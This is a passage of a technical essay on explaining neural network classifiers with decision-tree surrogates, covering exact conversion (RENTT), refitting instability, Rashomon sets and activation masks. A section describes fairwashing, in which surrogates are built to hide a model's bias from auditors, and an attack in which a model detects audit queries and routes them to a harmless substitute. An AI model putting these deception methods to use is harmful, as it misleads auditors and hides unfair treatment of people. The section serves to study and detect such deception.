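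Other researchers still design methods for neurons with several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents one such method for language models and compares its descriptions with those of an older method, which describes one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B as activating on the words "is", "be" and "it". Even if accurate, this description would do little to explain a decision that depended on the neuron.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a behaviour depends on rather than what each one means. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents" and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". They then ranked the neurons by estimated influence and replaced the activations of all but the top ones with averages. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the preference.

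Earlier studies had found much larger sets, partly because they used layer outputs, which already mix the neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues suggest that individual neurons are a better unit because the network applies its non-linear function to each one separately. Hada and colleagues similarly found that a tree for VGG16 needed many more features after they mixed the activations. Both results make it more plausible that a small set of neurons can be responsible for a decision, but they don't show that a person could say what each neuron means.

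Most of this evidence comes from language models far larger than LeNet-5. LeNet-5 has only 16 detectors for ten kinds of clothing, so each detector probably has to help identify several kinds, and the figures of 70% and 90% are weak evidence about it. Nanda also worries that knowing each neuron's meaning will not reveal what neurons do in combination. Each decision node in a sparse oblique tree combines neurons, so even a reader who understood 32 neurons well would still have to work out what each node does.

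### Writing a network as a tree

A tree can agree with a ReLU network on every possible input. Each ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise, and the network's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on. For all inputs with the same pattern, the same neurons pass on their weighted sums and the rest output zero, so the network is linear: its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A tree can find the pattern by testing one neuron at a time, and each test is an oblique split.

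Consider a small classifier part with two activations as inputs and two hidden neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, *z*₁ − *z*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *z*₂ − 1)

It computes the score *s* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.5 and answers "sneaker" if *s* is at least 0 and "bag" otherwise. The equivalent tree first tests whether *z*₁ − *z*₂ is positive, then whether *z*₂ − 1 is positive. Each combination of answers gives a different formula for the score:

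| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Score | Answer is "sneaker" when |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −0.5 | never |
| off | on | 0.5 − *z*₂ | never, because *z*₂ is above 1 |
| on | off | 2*z*₁ − 2*z*₂ − 0.5 | *z*₁ − *z*₂ ≥ 0.25 |
| on | on | 2*z*₁ − 3*z*₂ + 0.5 | 2*z*₁ − 3*z*₂ ≥ −0.5 |

For an image with *z*₁ = 3 and *z*₂ = 2, both neurons are on, each with an activation of 1, so the network's score is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The last row of the table gives 6 − 6 + 0.5, which is also 0.5, and both models classify the image as "sneaker".

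Two neurons give four on/off patterns, and testing the score in each pattern gives eight leaves. When *h*₁ is off, the answer is always "bag", so a single leaf can replace that half of the tree. The pruned tree has four tests and five leaves.

A network with more layers needs one further step. The second layer's inputs are the first layer's activations, so the test for a second-layer neuron depends on which first-layer neurons are on. For a network with two hidden layers, the output before any final non-linear function is

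W₂A₂W₁A₁W₀*x*,

where each W is a layer's table of weights (including the biases) and each A is a table with a 1 on its diagonal for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Once the pattern is known, the product is a single table of weights that applies directly to the input. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, work through a network with two neurons in its first hidden layer and three in its second. The tree needs four versions of the test for the first neuron in the second layer, one for each pattern of the two neurons before it. All five neurons together have up to 32 patterns.

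*N* hidden neurons have up to 2ᴺ activation patterns. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, use this relation to represent trees as networks. They design networks whose output is constant within each pattern and show that *M* neurons can represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves. The network is much smaller than the tree because many of the tree's branches share the same weights.

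To choose among several classes, the tree also has to find the highest score. *Learning Prescriptive ReLU Networks* (2023) does this by comparing every pair of outputs, which adds K(K − 1)/2 levels to the tree for K classes. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an algorithm that converts a trained network with a single output into a program of nested if-then-else statements.

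The classifier part of LeNet-5 has 204 hidden neurons. If they are ReLUs, they have up to 2²⁰⁴ activation patterns, or about 10⁶¹, and comparing the ten classes in pairs adds 45 levels to the tree. Even a single path would be unreadable, because it would contain 204 tests with up to 400 weights each, or about 81,600 weights in total. The layers have only 59,134 parameters, so reading the network directly would be a better way to get an exact account.

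### RENTT and the branches that data reach

Monke and colleagues avoid most of these branches by building only the ones that their data reach. Their algorithm, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), runs the examples through the network and records which neurons are on after each layer. For every pattern that occurs, it multiplies out the weights and adds the corresponding node to the tree. Fashion-MNIST's 60,000 training images can produce at most 60,000 patterns, a tiny fraction of 10⁶¹, but there may still be a separate pattern for nearly every image.

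Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with ECDT, an earlier exact method by Nguyen and colleagues, on three small data sets about iris flowers, diabetes and cars. RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden neurons to the power 1.3 to 1.5, and its memory use to the power 1.7 to 1.9. For ECDT, the powers were about 19 for time and 8.6 for memory. Extrapolating to 10,000 hidden neurons, they estimate that RENTT would need between 3 and 30 minutes, and ECDT about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years.

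The power-law estimate for ECDT can hold only for the small networks on which ECDT was able to run, because a tree that can double in size with every neuron grows exponentially. The comparison still clearly shows that skipping unused branches saves an enormous amount of work.

Memory remains a problem for RENTT. At 10,000 hidden neurons it would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes, while the workstation in the experiments had 96. Image networks are especially demanding because a convolutional layer has a separate neuron for each position of each detector, and each neuron adds a level to the tree. Many image networks also have max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small patch. The tree needs six more comparisons to rank the four activations in a 2 × 2 patch. Monke and colleagues show mathematically how to convert convolutional and recurrent networks, but their code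 handles only fully connected ones. The code could in principle convert the classifier part of LeNet-5, which is fully connected.

Exactness also depends on the activation function. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so each test has two outcomes. Smooth functions such as tanh have no straight pieces, so RENTT has to approximate them with straight pieces in the hidden layers. Using more pieces improves the approximation but makes the tree grow much faster.

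RENTT builds branches only for the patterns of active neurons that the training pictures produce. If a new picture produces one of these patterns, the tree's output is the same as the network's, up to rounding. Otherwise, the picture reaches a missing branch and the tree gives no answer.

For example, the five images used earlier to show a node update produce only three of the four patterns in the small network above. None of them turns both neurons off, so RENTT would leave out that branch. A new image with *z*₁ = 0.5 and *z*₂ = 1 does turn both off. The network classifies it as "bag", but the tree has no branch for it. One could add the branch then, but this requires the network's weights, so the network has to be kept. Monke and colleagues also suggest removing only the patterns that no input could produce, which would make the tree exact everywhere but take much more time and memory.

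A TAO tree always gives an answer, even for an input unlike anything in its training data, and gives no warning when that answer differs from the network's. RENTT's missing branches are inconvenient, but they show when the tree no longer applies. With 204 hidden neurons, though, new pictures might often produce new patterns.

### The same outputs from different steps

Monke and colleagues write that their trees have the same "inner" logic as the networks. This is partly true, in that every test on a path corresponds to a neuron and its result shows whether that neuron is on. The tests in a TAO tree don't correspond to anything in particular in the layers the tree replaces.

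An exact tree also avoids the problem of the two activations that are always equal. RENTT computes the tree's tests from the network's weights instead of fitting them to its outputs, so if the network uses only *z*₁, the tests do too. A complete tree therefore shows which inputs the classifier part relies on.

The order of the tests in a tree does not show the order of the network's steps. The small tree above tests *h*₁ at the root, but a tree that tests *h*₂ first could give the same outputs. The network computes both neurons at once, so neither order describes it. In a deeper network, the second layer uses the activations computed by the first, whereas the tree applies every test to the original inputs, using weights that the network never stores.

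Simplifying the tree makes its steps differ further from the network's. When *h*₁ is off, the five-leaf tree predicts "bag" without testing *h*₂, but the network still computes *h*₂ and subtracts it from the score. Skipping the test changes no prediction and makes the tree a little easier to read, but the tree no longer corresponds to the neurons.

Monke and colleagues accept that their exact trees are too complex to understand directly. They instead use the trees to calculate an explanation, in the form of an importance score for each input feature, and compare these scores with those from Shapley-based methods.

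### How hard it is to find a small faithful tree

*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) points out that for any classifier and any finite data set, some decision tree matches the classifier on every example, if necessary by overfitting. Such a tree can be found efficiently, but in the worst case it has a leaf for each example and only stores the classifier's answers. Agreement on the training data is therefore informative only when the tree has far fewer leaves than there are examples.

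Some functions have no small tree of a given kind. Suppose a network has 20 inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes whether the number of ones is odd. An axis-aligned tree has to check all 20 inputs on every path, because changing any one of them changes the answer, so it needs 2²⁰ leaves, about a million. An oblique tree can add up the inputs and compare the total with 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, which takes only 21 leaves. Oblique splits can therefore make an exact tree small, but each split here uses all 20 inputs, so it is not sparse.

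Even when a small exact tree exists, finding it can be hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses the fact that any Boolean circuit (a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates) can be efficiently turned into an equivalent neural network. If a logical formula is turned into a network this way, a tree with one leaf labelled "false" matches the network on all inputs only if no assignment of values makes the formula true. Deciding this is as hard as the satisfiability problem. So unless P = NP, no efficient method can always check whether even a one-leaf tree matches a network on all inputs, or always find the smallest tree that does.

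Researchers have proved related results about explanations of single predictions. A sufficient reason is a set of features that, once fixed, guarantees the prediction, or makes it very likely, whatever the other features are. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that even approximating the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard or harder for ReLU networks. With *n* features, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set at most *n*^(1/2 − ε) times the smallest size, for any small positive ε, unless P = NP. Applied to 400 features, this asymptotic result would give a factor a little under 20. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves a similar result for contrastive explanations, which identify features whose change could alter the prediction. For these, even finding a set from which no feature can be removed is hard.

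These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier than networks built from difficult formulas. Vidal and Ferry stress that NP-hard problems can be tractable in practice, and they report that general optimisation software has become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. For tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many trees, some methods already produce a smaller model that matches the original on every input. One such method searches for an input on which the two models differ, adds it as a constraint and repeats until no such input remains.

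Someone could try the same with a hybrid tree by searching for activations on which the tree and M disagree. A tree with 12 leaves probably can't agree with M everywhere, but the search would show where they differ. To be relevant to real pictures, the search would have to stay within the activations that pictures can produce. Vidal and Ferry describe work on tree ensembles that similarly restricts the guarantee to a region of plausible inputs.

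### Training the network to suit a small tree

So far the network has been fixed and the tree has had to adapt to it. Tree regularisation instead trains the network so that a small tree can imitate it. The network minimises

Σₙ L(*y*ₙ, *f*(*x*ₙ; *θ*)) + λΩ(*θ*),

where *θ* stands for the network's weights, the first term measures its errors on the true labels *y*ₙ, and Ω(*θ*) is the average path length of a tree fitted to the network's own predictions. A network whose behaviour requires a long, complicated tree pays a larger penalty. The tree is axis-aligned and tests the original inputs, so for medical data each test refers to something a doctor can recognise.

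Gradient descent cannot use this penalty directly, because fitting a tree is not smooth. The method therefore trains a second, small network to predict the average path length from the main network's weights, and uses that prediction as the penalty. The prediction can be unreliable, because Wu and colleagues found that ordinary tree software considered a random selection of features and so produced different trees on different runs. Holding the random choices constant reduced the mean squared error of the predicted path lengths from 0.116 to 0.024.

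Wu and colleagues also found that a single tree for all inputs was often too restrictive. A strong penalty makes the network too simple and less accurate, while a weak one leaves the tree too complicated to follow. They therefore divide the inputs into regions that experts already recognise and give each region its own tree. For example, patients who have just had surgery get a different tree from those who have not, because doctors do not expect the same rules to apply to both groups.

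Penalising the sum of path lengths across all regions worked badly because the network could reduce the total by becoming trivial in an easy region while remaining complicated in a hard one. Penalising only the region with the longest paths solved this but made training about nine times slower, because the longest paths alternated between two regions. Wu and colleagues settled on penalising the few most complicated regions at once.

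The regional trees agree with their networks on about 89% of inputs on average. Wu and colleagues do not consider perfect fidelity desirable, which fits Rudin's point that nobody would need the original model if a surrogate matched it completely. But at 89% fidelity, the tree wrongly predicts the network's output for roughly one input in nine, and these may include the cases the network was chosen to handle.

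Tree regularisation cannot explain a network that is already in use, because it produces a different network. The penalty also depends only on the network's predictions, so it does not directly influence how the network computes them. The problem of the two equal activations therefore remains.

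## Different trees that fit the same network

The two activations that are always equal are an extreme case of a common problem. Many different trees can imitate the same network about equally well, and which one a researcher ends up with depends partly on choices unrelated to the network. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that one network and data set could conceivably give very different trees, because training can stop at different local optima and the network's features can be correlated or redundant.

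### Three trees for one LeNet-5

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán show three trees that they fitted to LeNet-5's activations on Fashion-MNIST. They used different values of λ, the penalty on weights, and of α, which shifts that penalty between the root and the leaves. Each tree has 11 decision nodes, 12 leaves and a depth of 4.

| | 11.7% tree | 12.4% tree | 13.0% tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ and α | 0.001 and 1 | 1 and 0.25 | 100 and −0.25 |
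| Training error | 5.4% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| Non-zero parameters | 1,298 | 1,606 | 1,701 |
| Non-zero weights at the root | 122 | 253 | 341 |
| Images on each side of the root | 34,274 and 25,726 | 31,122 and 28,878 | 34,596 and 25,404 |
| Largest group after two tests | 22,487 | 18,284 | 21,249 |
| Smallest leaf | 359 | 1,030 | 1,273 |
| Fewest weights at any node | 32 | 20 | 25 |

(The paper prints 31,112 for one side of the 12.4% tree's root, but the nodes below it add up to 31,122.)

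The 13.0% tree makes 130 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images than the 11.7% tree, a larger gap than chance in the choice of test images would usually produce. But the 11.7% tree has the highest error rate of the three on the training images, so the error rates give little reason to treat any one of these trees as the true account of the network.

The root of the 11.7% tree gives weight to 30% of the activations, and the root of the 13.0% tree to 85%. At least 219 activations therefore have weight at one root but not at the other. The figure of 122 depends at least as much on how much sparsity the researchers asked for at the root as on the network.

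The trees also group the classes differently. The root splits of the 11.7% and 12.4% trees differ enough in size that at least 3,152 training images, more than half the number in a class, must fall on different sides in the two trees. After two tests, the 11.7% tree keeps 22,487 images together, mostly dresses, pullovers, trousers and T-shirts. The largest group in the 12.4% tree after two tests has 18,284 images, so that tree has already separated at least 4,203 of those 22,487 images from the others. The group sizes in the 11.7% and 13.0% trees are closer, which is consistent with similar groupings but does not prove them.

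Only the 11.7% tree has a node that uses 32 activations to separate sneakers from 359 bags. Every leaf in the other trees has at least 1,000 images, so those trees don't set the 359 bags apart. The 32 activations are still enough to separate these bags from the sneakers, but the idea that the network makes this particular distinction, between sneakers and an odd minority of bags, comes from one tree.

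Varying α alone reduced the number of non-zero parameters from about 5,000 to 220, with roughly similar test errors except perhaps for the sparsest tree. A tree with a leaf for each of the ten classes needs at least nine decision nodes, so 220 parameters allow at most about 24 weights per node on average. The 11.7% tree has 117 weights per node on average. An estimate of how many neurons the network needs for a typical distinction therefore depends on which tree is used.

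The VGG16 trees raise the same difficulty. Hada and colleagues observe that their chosen tree ignores 83% of the activations, and suggest that some of the network's neurons are practically redundant. But that share varies with the penalty, from 46% for the tree with the weakest of the three penalties to 95% for the tree with the strongest.

### Two correlated activations

A small example shows how such differences arise. Suppose two activations, *z*₁ and *z*₂, are each either 1 (on) or 0 (off), and the network answers "sneaker" if at least one is on. The training data consist of 200 images:

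| *z*₁ | *z*₂ | Images | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 90 | sneaker |
| on | off | 5 | sneaker |
| off | on | 5 | sneaker |
| off | off | 100 | bag |

The correlation between the activations is 0.90. A researcher fits a tree with one decision node, where each weight is 0 or 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The test *z*₁ + *z*₂ ≥ 0.5 matches the network on every image and has an objective value of 2λ. The tests *z*₁ ≥ 0.5 and *z*₂ ≥ 0.5 each disagree with the network on five images and have an objective value of 5 + λ. A tree with no test disagrees with the network on 100 images.

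If λ is below 5, the best tree uses both activations. Between 5 and 95 it uses only one, and above 95 it makes no split. In the middle range the two one-activation trees are exactly tied, so chance decides between them. Suppose the researcher draws 200 new images of the same kind, and *z*₁ alone is on in seven of them and *z*₂ alone in three. Testing *z*₁ gives three errors and testing *z*₂ gives seven, so the tree uses *z*₁. If the counts were four and six instead, it would use *z*₂. In a larger tree, random starting weights can also change which activations the tree uses, because they influence which images reach each node and where TAO stops.

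Each one-activation tree agrees with the network on 97.5% of the original 200 images. A researcher who saw only the tree that tests *z*₁ might report that the network relies on *z*₁ and ignores *z*₂. With another sample, the researcher would report the opposite, and both reports would be wrong. A tree's fidelity therefore doesn't justify a claim about the network if an equally faithful tree contradicts that claim.

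A statement that holds for all the trees is better supported, but it can still be false. Every tree fitted with λ between 5 and 95 uses a single activation, but the network uses two. The trees agree because of the penalty, so refitting them on new images would not reveal the error, but fitting a tree with λ = 2 would. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the trees differ in their settings as well as their samples and starting weights. In this example, listing every activation that appeared in any of the trees would also have identified both activations the network uses.

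### How often refitting changes the tree

Hada and colleagues fitted trees to VGG16 from five different random starting trees and report very similar results. This is reassuring, but five runs are few. If a feature of the tree appeared in all five, it might still be missing from some further runs, and the formula used earlier for perfect agreement puts the upper limit on that share at 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. Hada and colleagues also reply that they test their findings on the original network, so a change to the activations that works there works regardless of which tree suggested it. Such a test shows whether the change works, but another tree could suggest different neurons that work just as well.

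Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) ran a larger study of refitting in *Approximation Trees*. They trained a random forest, a large collection of trees that vote, and fitted 100 small axis-aligned trees to it. For each fit, they generated new inputs by slightly altering real ones and labelled them with the forest's predictions. The forest never changed, so any difference between the 100 trees came from the generated inputs.

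In the baseline version, each fit used nine times as many generated inputs as there were training examples. In the stabilised version, the algorithm estimates at each node the probability that a fresh sample would favour a different split. It generates more inputs until this probability is low or the number reaches 500,000. In the counts below, two trees are the same only if all their features and thresholds match.

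| Data | Different trees in 100 baseline fits | Different trees in 100 stabilised fits | Fits that gave the most common stabilised tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |

The baseline and stabilised trees agreed with the forest about equally often, so measuring fidelity would not have revealed the problem. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker accept a tree whose structure is partly due to chance if it replaces the original model, because the tree still correctly explains its own predictions. They require the tree to be reproducible if people want to use it to learn about the original model.

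These numbers probably overstate the problem for the hybrid trees, because a small change at the top of a greedy tree alters everything below it, while TAO keeps revising the whole tree. But neither paper on the hybrid trees reports how many different trees repeated fits produce.

Correlated features make a tree especially unstable. In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) fitted trees to a forest trained on breast cancer data, in which the radius, perimeter and area of the cell nuclei all measure size. They counted trees as the same if they tested the same features in the same places. The most common tree appeared in only 11 of 100 fits without their stabilisation method, and in 94 of 100 with it. The other six trees tested the perimeter first instead of the radius.

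Their method chooses the sample size by comparing the best tree with each rival. If *d* is the difference between their average losses, σ² is the variance of the difference on single examples, and *Z* depends on how much risk of a switch one accepts (about 1.64 for 5%), the sample has to be larger than

2*Z*²σ²/*d*².

Suppose that in the example above, *z*₁ alone is on in 3% of all images and *z*₂ alone in 2%. The per-image difference in loss between the two one-activation trees then has a mean of 0.01 and a variance of about 0.05, and roughly 2,700 images are enough to choose *z*₁ reliably. If the shares are 2.6% and 2.4%, a reliable choice takes about 68,000 images, more than the 60,000 training images in Fashion-MNIST, and if the shares are equal, no sample is large enough.

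Stabilising a tree does not rule out other good ones. With 68,000 images, the fitted tree would nearly always use *z*₁, but only because a tree using *z*₁ matches the network on an extra 0.2% of images. The researcher would then rarely see the rival tree, even though it is almost as faithful.

### Sets of equally good models

The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different models with similar performance the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set makes this precise. If *f*\* is a reference model and L measures loss, the set contains every model *f* of a given type for which

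L(*f*) ≤ (1 + τ)L(*f*\*),

where τ is the extra loss one will tolerate. With test error as a rough stand-in for the loss, and the 11.7% tree as the reference, all three Fashion-MNIST trees are in the set for τ = 0.12.

Vidal and Ferry see the effect as an opportunity to choose a model from the set that is also simple or fair, without giving up accuracy. This makes sense when the chosen model will make the decisions, but it is risky for a surrogate, because a fair surrogate does not make the original model fair. Even an honest researcher who picks the tree with the most intuitive hierarchy may be selecting for how convincing the explanation sounds.

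*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tests whether explanations can be used to tell such models apart. It uses a known attack to make explanations point to harmless features instead of the one the model depends on. AXE, the quality measure it proposes, always scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. A fidelity measure based only on matching outputs cannot rank one surrogate above another when both match equally well.

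### Surrogates chosen to mislead

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a dishonest company could exploit this freedom. In their scenario, people complain about a model's decisions, and the company answers with a readable surrogate that looks fairer than the model. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists (chains of if-then rules) that minimise

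(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ*K*,

where *K* is the number of rules and β sets how much a fair appearance counts. They generated 50 rule lists for each of 12 settings, kept those with at most half the model's unfairness, and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

On US census data, a random forest that predicted high incomes had an unfairness of 0.13 between men and women. The chosen rule list agreed with it on 90.8% of the people who had complained, but had an unfairness of only 0.058. An auditing tool ranked being male as the second most important feature for the forest and the least important for the rule list. On ProPublica's data about repeat offending, unfairness between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 74.8%, so an auditor who insisted on a close match would have rejected that list.

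Within each group, the surrogate's rate of favourable predictions can differ from the model's by at most the share of the group on which the two disagree. The surrogate therefore cannot reduce unfairness by more than the sum of the two groups' disagreement rates. The rule list for the census data reduced it by 0.072. If the groups are the same size, an overall disagreement of 3.6% could be enough to produce that reduction, so an auditor who demanded 96% fidelity could not rule it out.

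A later study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), used four data sets and four kinds of model, including neural networks. It found simple surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the model and had fidelity above 92% on the census data, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit card defaults and 81% on repeat offending. The credit card result is less alarming because those models' unfairness was at most 0.04 to begin with. The surrogates performed similarly on people who were not in the data used to build them, so an auditor can't expect to expose one by testing it on different people. Surrogates built for one model also often matched other models trained on the same data.

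*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested how such explanations affect people's trust in a model used for bail decisions. The 47 participants had relevant expertise and were shown only explanations of the model. The supposed black box was itself readable, so the researchers could establish whether people would trust it if they saw how it worked. Aïvodji and colleagues describe the work as examining whether a surrogate can have high fidelity while using very different features that look innocuous. Correlated features make this possible; if a model used race, for instance, a surrogate might match most of its answers by using postcodes.

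### Detecting a misleading surrogate

Because overall fidelity is a poor detector of fairwashing, researchers have proposed other checks. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes two. One compares the surrogate's fidelity in different subgroups, since a surrogate that hides discrimination may have to disagree with the model more often in one group. However, any imperfect surrogate has some gap of this kind. The other check computes the range of unfairness among all surrogates with similar fidelity. If the range is wide, a company could have picked a flattering surrogate, though this does not prove that it did. Aïvodji and colleagues found a wider range on the census data than on the data about repeat offending, which is consistent with the deception being easier on the census data. The 2026 paper concludes that no method can completely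 eliminate fairwashing in general.

Evidence from outside the company helps an auditor. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers a platform that falsifies its answers to an auditor. In its example, an auditor with no other source wrongly judges the platform fair once the manipulation rate passes 32%. An auditor who can compare the answers with a second source, even an imperfect one, finds more contradictions as the platform falsifies more.

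The best second source for a surrogate is the original model. Anyone who can run it on real cases can measure its unfairness without a surrogate, provided it is the model in actual use. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack in which a biased model detects an auditor's artificial queries and passes them to a harmless substitute. Researchers who have the network's weights, as the hybrid method requires, do not face this problem.

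### Reporting several trees together

One remedy is to publish several trees and claim only what they have in common. For LeNet-5, the three printed trees support the claim that some distinctions need few activations, since the sparsest node in each tree uses between 20 and 32. They do not support the claim that the first split needs a fixed number of neurons, or that the classes form a single hierarchy.

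The comparison could also count how often the trees choose the same activations. If the three roots had picked their 122, 253 and 341 activations at random from the 400, about 66 would appear in all three. For nodes with 32, 20 and 25 weights, the expected number is 0.1, so even a few shared activations would be notable, provided the nodes separated the same classes. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán do not report these overlaps.

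Several trees are harder to read than one. The three trees together have 33 decision nodes and 4,605 non-zero parameters, far fewer than the 59,134 parameters in the layers they replace. But the same image can take a different path through each tree, which leaves the reader with three explanations to reconcile. A table of how often each activation appears would be shorter, but it would not show the path from an image to its class, which was the reason for using a tree.

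A simpler option is to print one tree with a measure of its stability, such as the share of refits in which each split recurs. Readers would see which splits to doubt, but not what the alternatives were. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) treats stability as a separate criterion from fidelity and interpretability when comparing four algorithms for surrogate trees.

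## Changing the network to test what the tree says

Comparing several trees can show that a claim depends on the choice of tree, but not which activations the network relies on, because all the trees learn from the same pictures and the same answers. In the earlier example of two activations that are always equal, someone who can change activations inside the network can find this out with one picture by setting *z*₂ to zero, leaving *z*₁ as it is, and seeing whether the answer changes.

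The division into F and M makes this easy. A researcher runs a picture through F, alters some of the activations and passes the altered list to M, without touching any weights. Hada and colleagues call the alteration a mask. For activation *i* it has the form

*z*′ᵢ = *m*ᵢ*z*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ,

where *m*ᵢ is usually 1 (keep) or 0 (remove) and *a*ᵢ is zero or a positive number. They choose the masks by reading the tree's weights, so each mask tests a prediction. If the tree describes M correctly, M should react to the altered activations as the tree does.

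### Forcing a branch

The basic mask sends every picture that reaches a decision node to the same child. Its derivation rests on two assumptions: the activations are non-negative, which is true of ReLUs, and the node's bias is zero. A picture then goes right if *w*·*z* ≥ 0 and left otherwise. The sum has a part with positive weights and a part with negative weights:

*w*·*z* = *P* − *N*,

where *P* adds up *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ over the positive weights and *N* adds up |*w*ᵢ|*z*ᵢ over the negative ones. Neither *P* nor *N* can be below zero. Zeroing every activation with a positive weight leaves −*N*, so the picture goes left. Zeroing every activation with a negative weight leaves *P*, so it goes right. Activations with a weight of zero can have any value.

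Suppose a node has weights 2, −3 and 0, with a "bag" leaf on the left and a "sneaker" leaf on the right, and a picture has activations 4, 1 and 8.

| Change | *z*₁ | *z*₂ | *z*₃ | 2*z*₁ − 3*z*₂ | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 8 | 5 | sneaker |
| Zero *z*₁ | 0 | 1 | 8 | −3 | bag |
| Zero *z*₂ | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | sneaker |

If another picture already has *z*₂ = 0, zeroing *z*₁ makes the sum exactly zero, and the rule sends the picture right. The mask therefore has an added term that raises *z*₂ to 0.1, which makes the sum −0.3 and sends the picture left.

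A large bias would stop the mask from working. With a bias of 4, the second row of the table would come to 1 instead of −3, and the picture would still be classified as a sneaker. Hada and colleagues report that the biases in their trees are negligible next to the weights. The 2024 version of their paper includes a VGG16 tree with biases of about −1.07 and −0.61 at two of its 15 decision nodes, but they took the masks from a different tree, the one with λ = 1.

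The derivation proves something only about the tree. Suppose the network's score is 2*z*₁ − 3*z*₂ + 0.5*z*₃, and it outputs "sneaker" when the score is at least zero. For the unaltered picture the score is 9, and both the network and the tree output "sneaker". Setting *z*₁ to zero changes the tree's output to "bag", but the network's score is −3 + 4 = 1, so it still outputs "sneaker". Hada and colleagues write that they "cannot guarantee anything in the masked net" and expect similar behaviour only because the tree imitates M well.

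### From a branch to a class

Hada and colleagues use node masks to try to control which class the network predicts. To send every picture to the "lion" leaf, they work out the node mask for each test on the path from the root to that leaf, and zero every activation that any of these masks would zero. To stop pictures from reaching "lion", they mask only the leaf's parent, in favour of its other child. To turn one class into another, they mask the parent of both leaves, which requires the leaves to share a parent, as "fire engine" and "school bus" do.

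Even in the tree, the guarantee for the last two kinds of mask does not cover every picture. An activation that the mask zeroes to control one node may also have a weight at other nodes, where zeroing it can send pictures of unrelated classes down a different branch. Hada and colleagues expect few such side effects because the masks are small.

### The VGG16 masks

They then applied the masks to the original VGG16 and ran all the training and test images through it.

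| Mask | Intended effect | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the 1,366 activations the tree uses | No change | Nearly the same predictions |
| All to one class | Every image gets the chosen class | Worked for all 16 classes |
| None to one class | No image gets the chosen class | Mostly worked, but some images kept the class |
| One class to another | Only that class changes | Mostly worked, but a few images of other classes changed too |

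With 83% of its inputs set to zero, M still classified the images almost as before. For the other masks, about 200 of the 8,192 activations were critical. Results were similar on MNIST, where the tree uses 505 of LeNet-5's 800 activations and about 40 were critical. The masks worked slightly better on training images than on test images.

Hada and colleagues present the outcomes as coloured grids, so the table above has no percentages. They show the class-to-class masks for six selected cases, covering three pairs of similar classes in both directions: airliner and warplane, fire engine and school bus, and container ship and speedboat. The network presumably confuses such pairs more easily than it would a lion and a speedboat, so these may be the easiest cases.

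The results are more impressive when compared with those from two other surrogates. Hada and colleagues also built all-to-one-class masks from a sparse linear classifier and a CART tree. Both sets of masks failed, and the linear classifier's failed for every class. CART's failure is unsurprising because it imitates VGG16 badly. But the linear classifier's masks gave very different results from the sparse tree's, even though its test error is only about two percentage points higher. Experiments on the network can therefore distinguish surrogates that a comparison of outputs would rate almost equally.

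### The added values

The added term in the masks raises a doubt about the all-to-one-class results. In one demonstration, Hada and colleagues used a picture from outside their data, for which the network rated Siberian husky, school bus and sports car the most probable classes. With the husky mask, the network classified the picture as a Siberian husky. With the eagle mask, it classified the picture as a bald eagle with high confidence, although it had given that class a probability near zero without the mask.

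Their charts for this picture show the average activation of each group of neurons. The scale runs from 0 to 0.27 before masking, from 1.12 to 1.26 after the husky mask, and from 1.32 to 1.37 after the eagle mask. The masks therefore seem to have removed some activations and raised the rest to several times their usual level.

If the added values dominate, M receives almost the same activations whatever the picture shows. The eagle mask's success on 3,200 test images would then be little more evidence than success on one. Hada and colleagues note that the added values would work on their own in the tree, and that replacing every picture's activations with a fixed list would make the manipulation obvious, because the network's output would be identical each time. Separate results for masks that only zero activations would remove this doubt, but they do not give any.

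### The Fashion-MNIST masks

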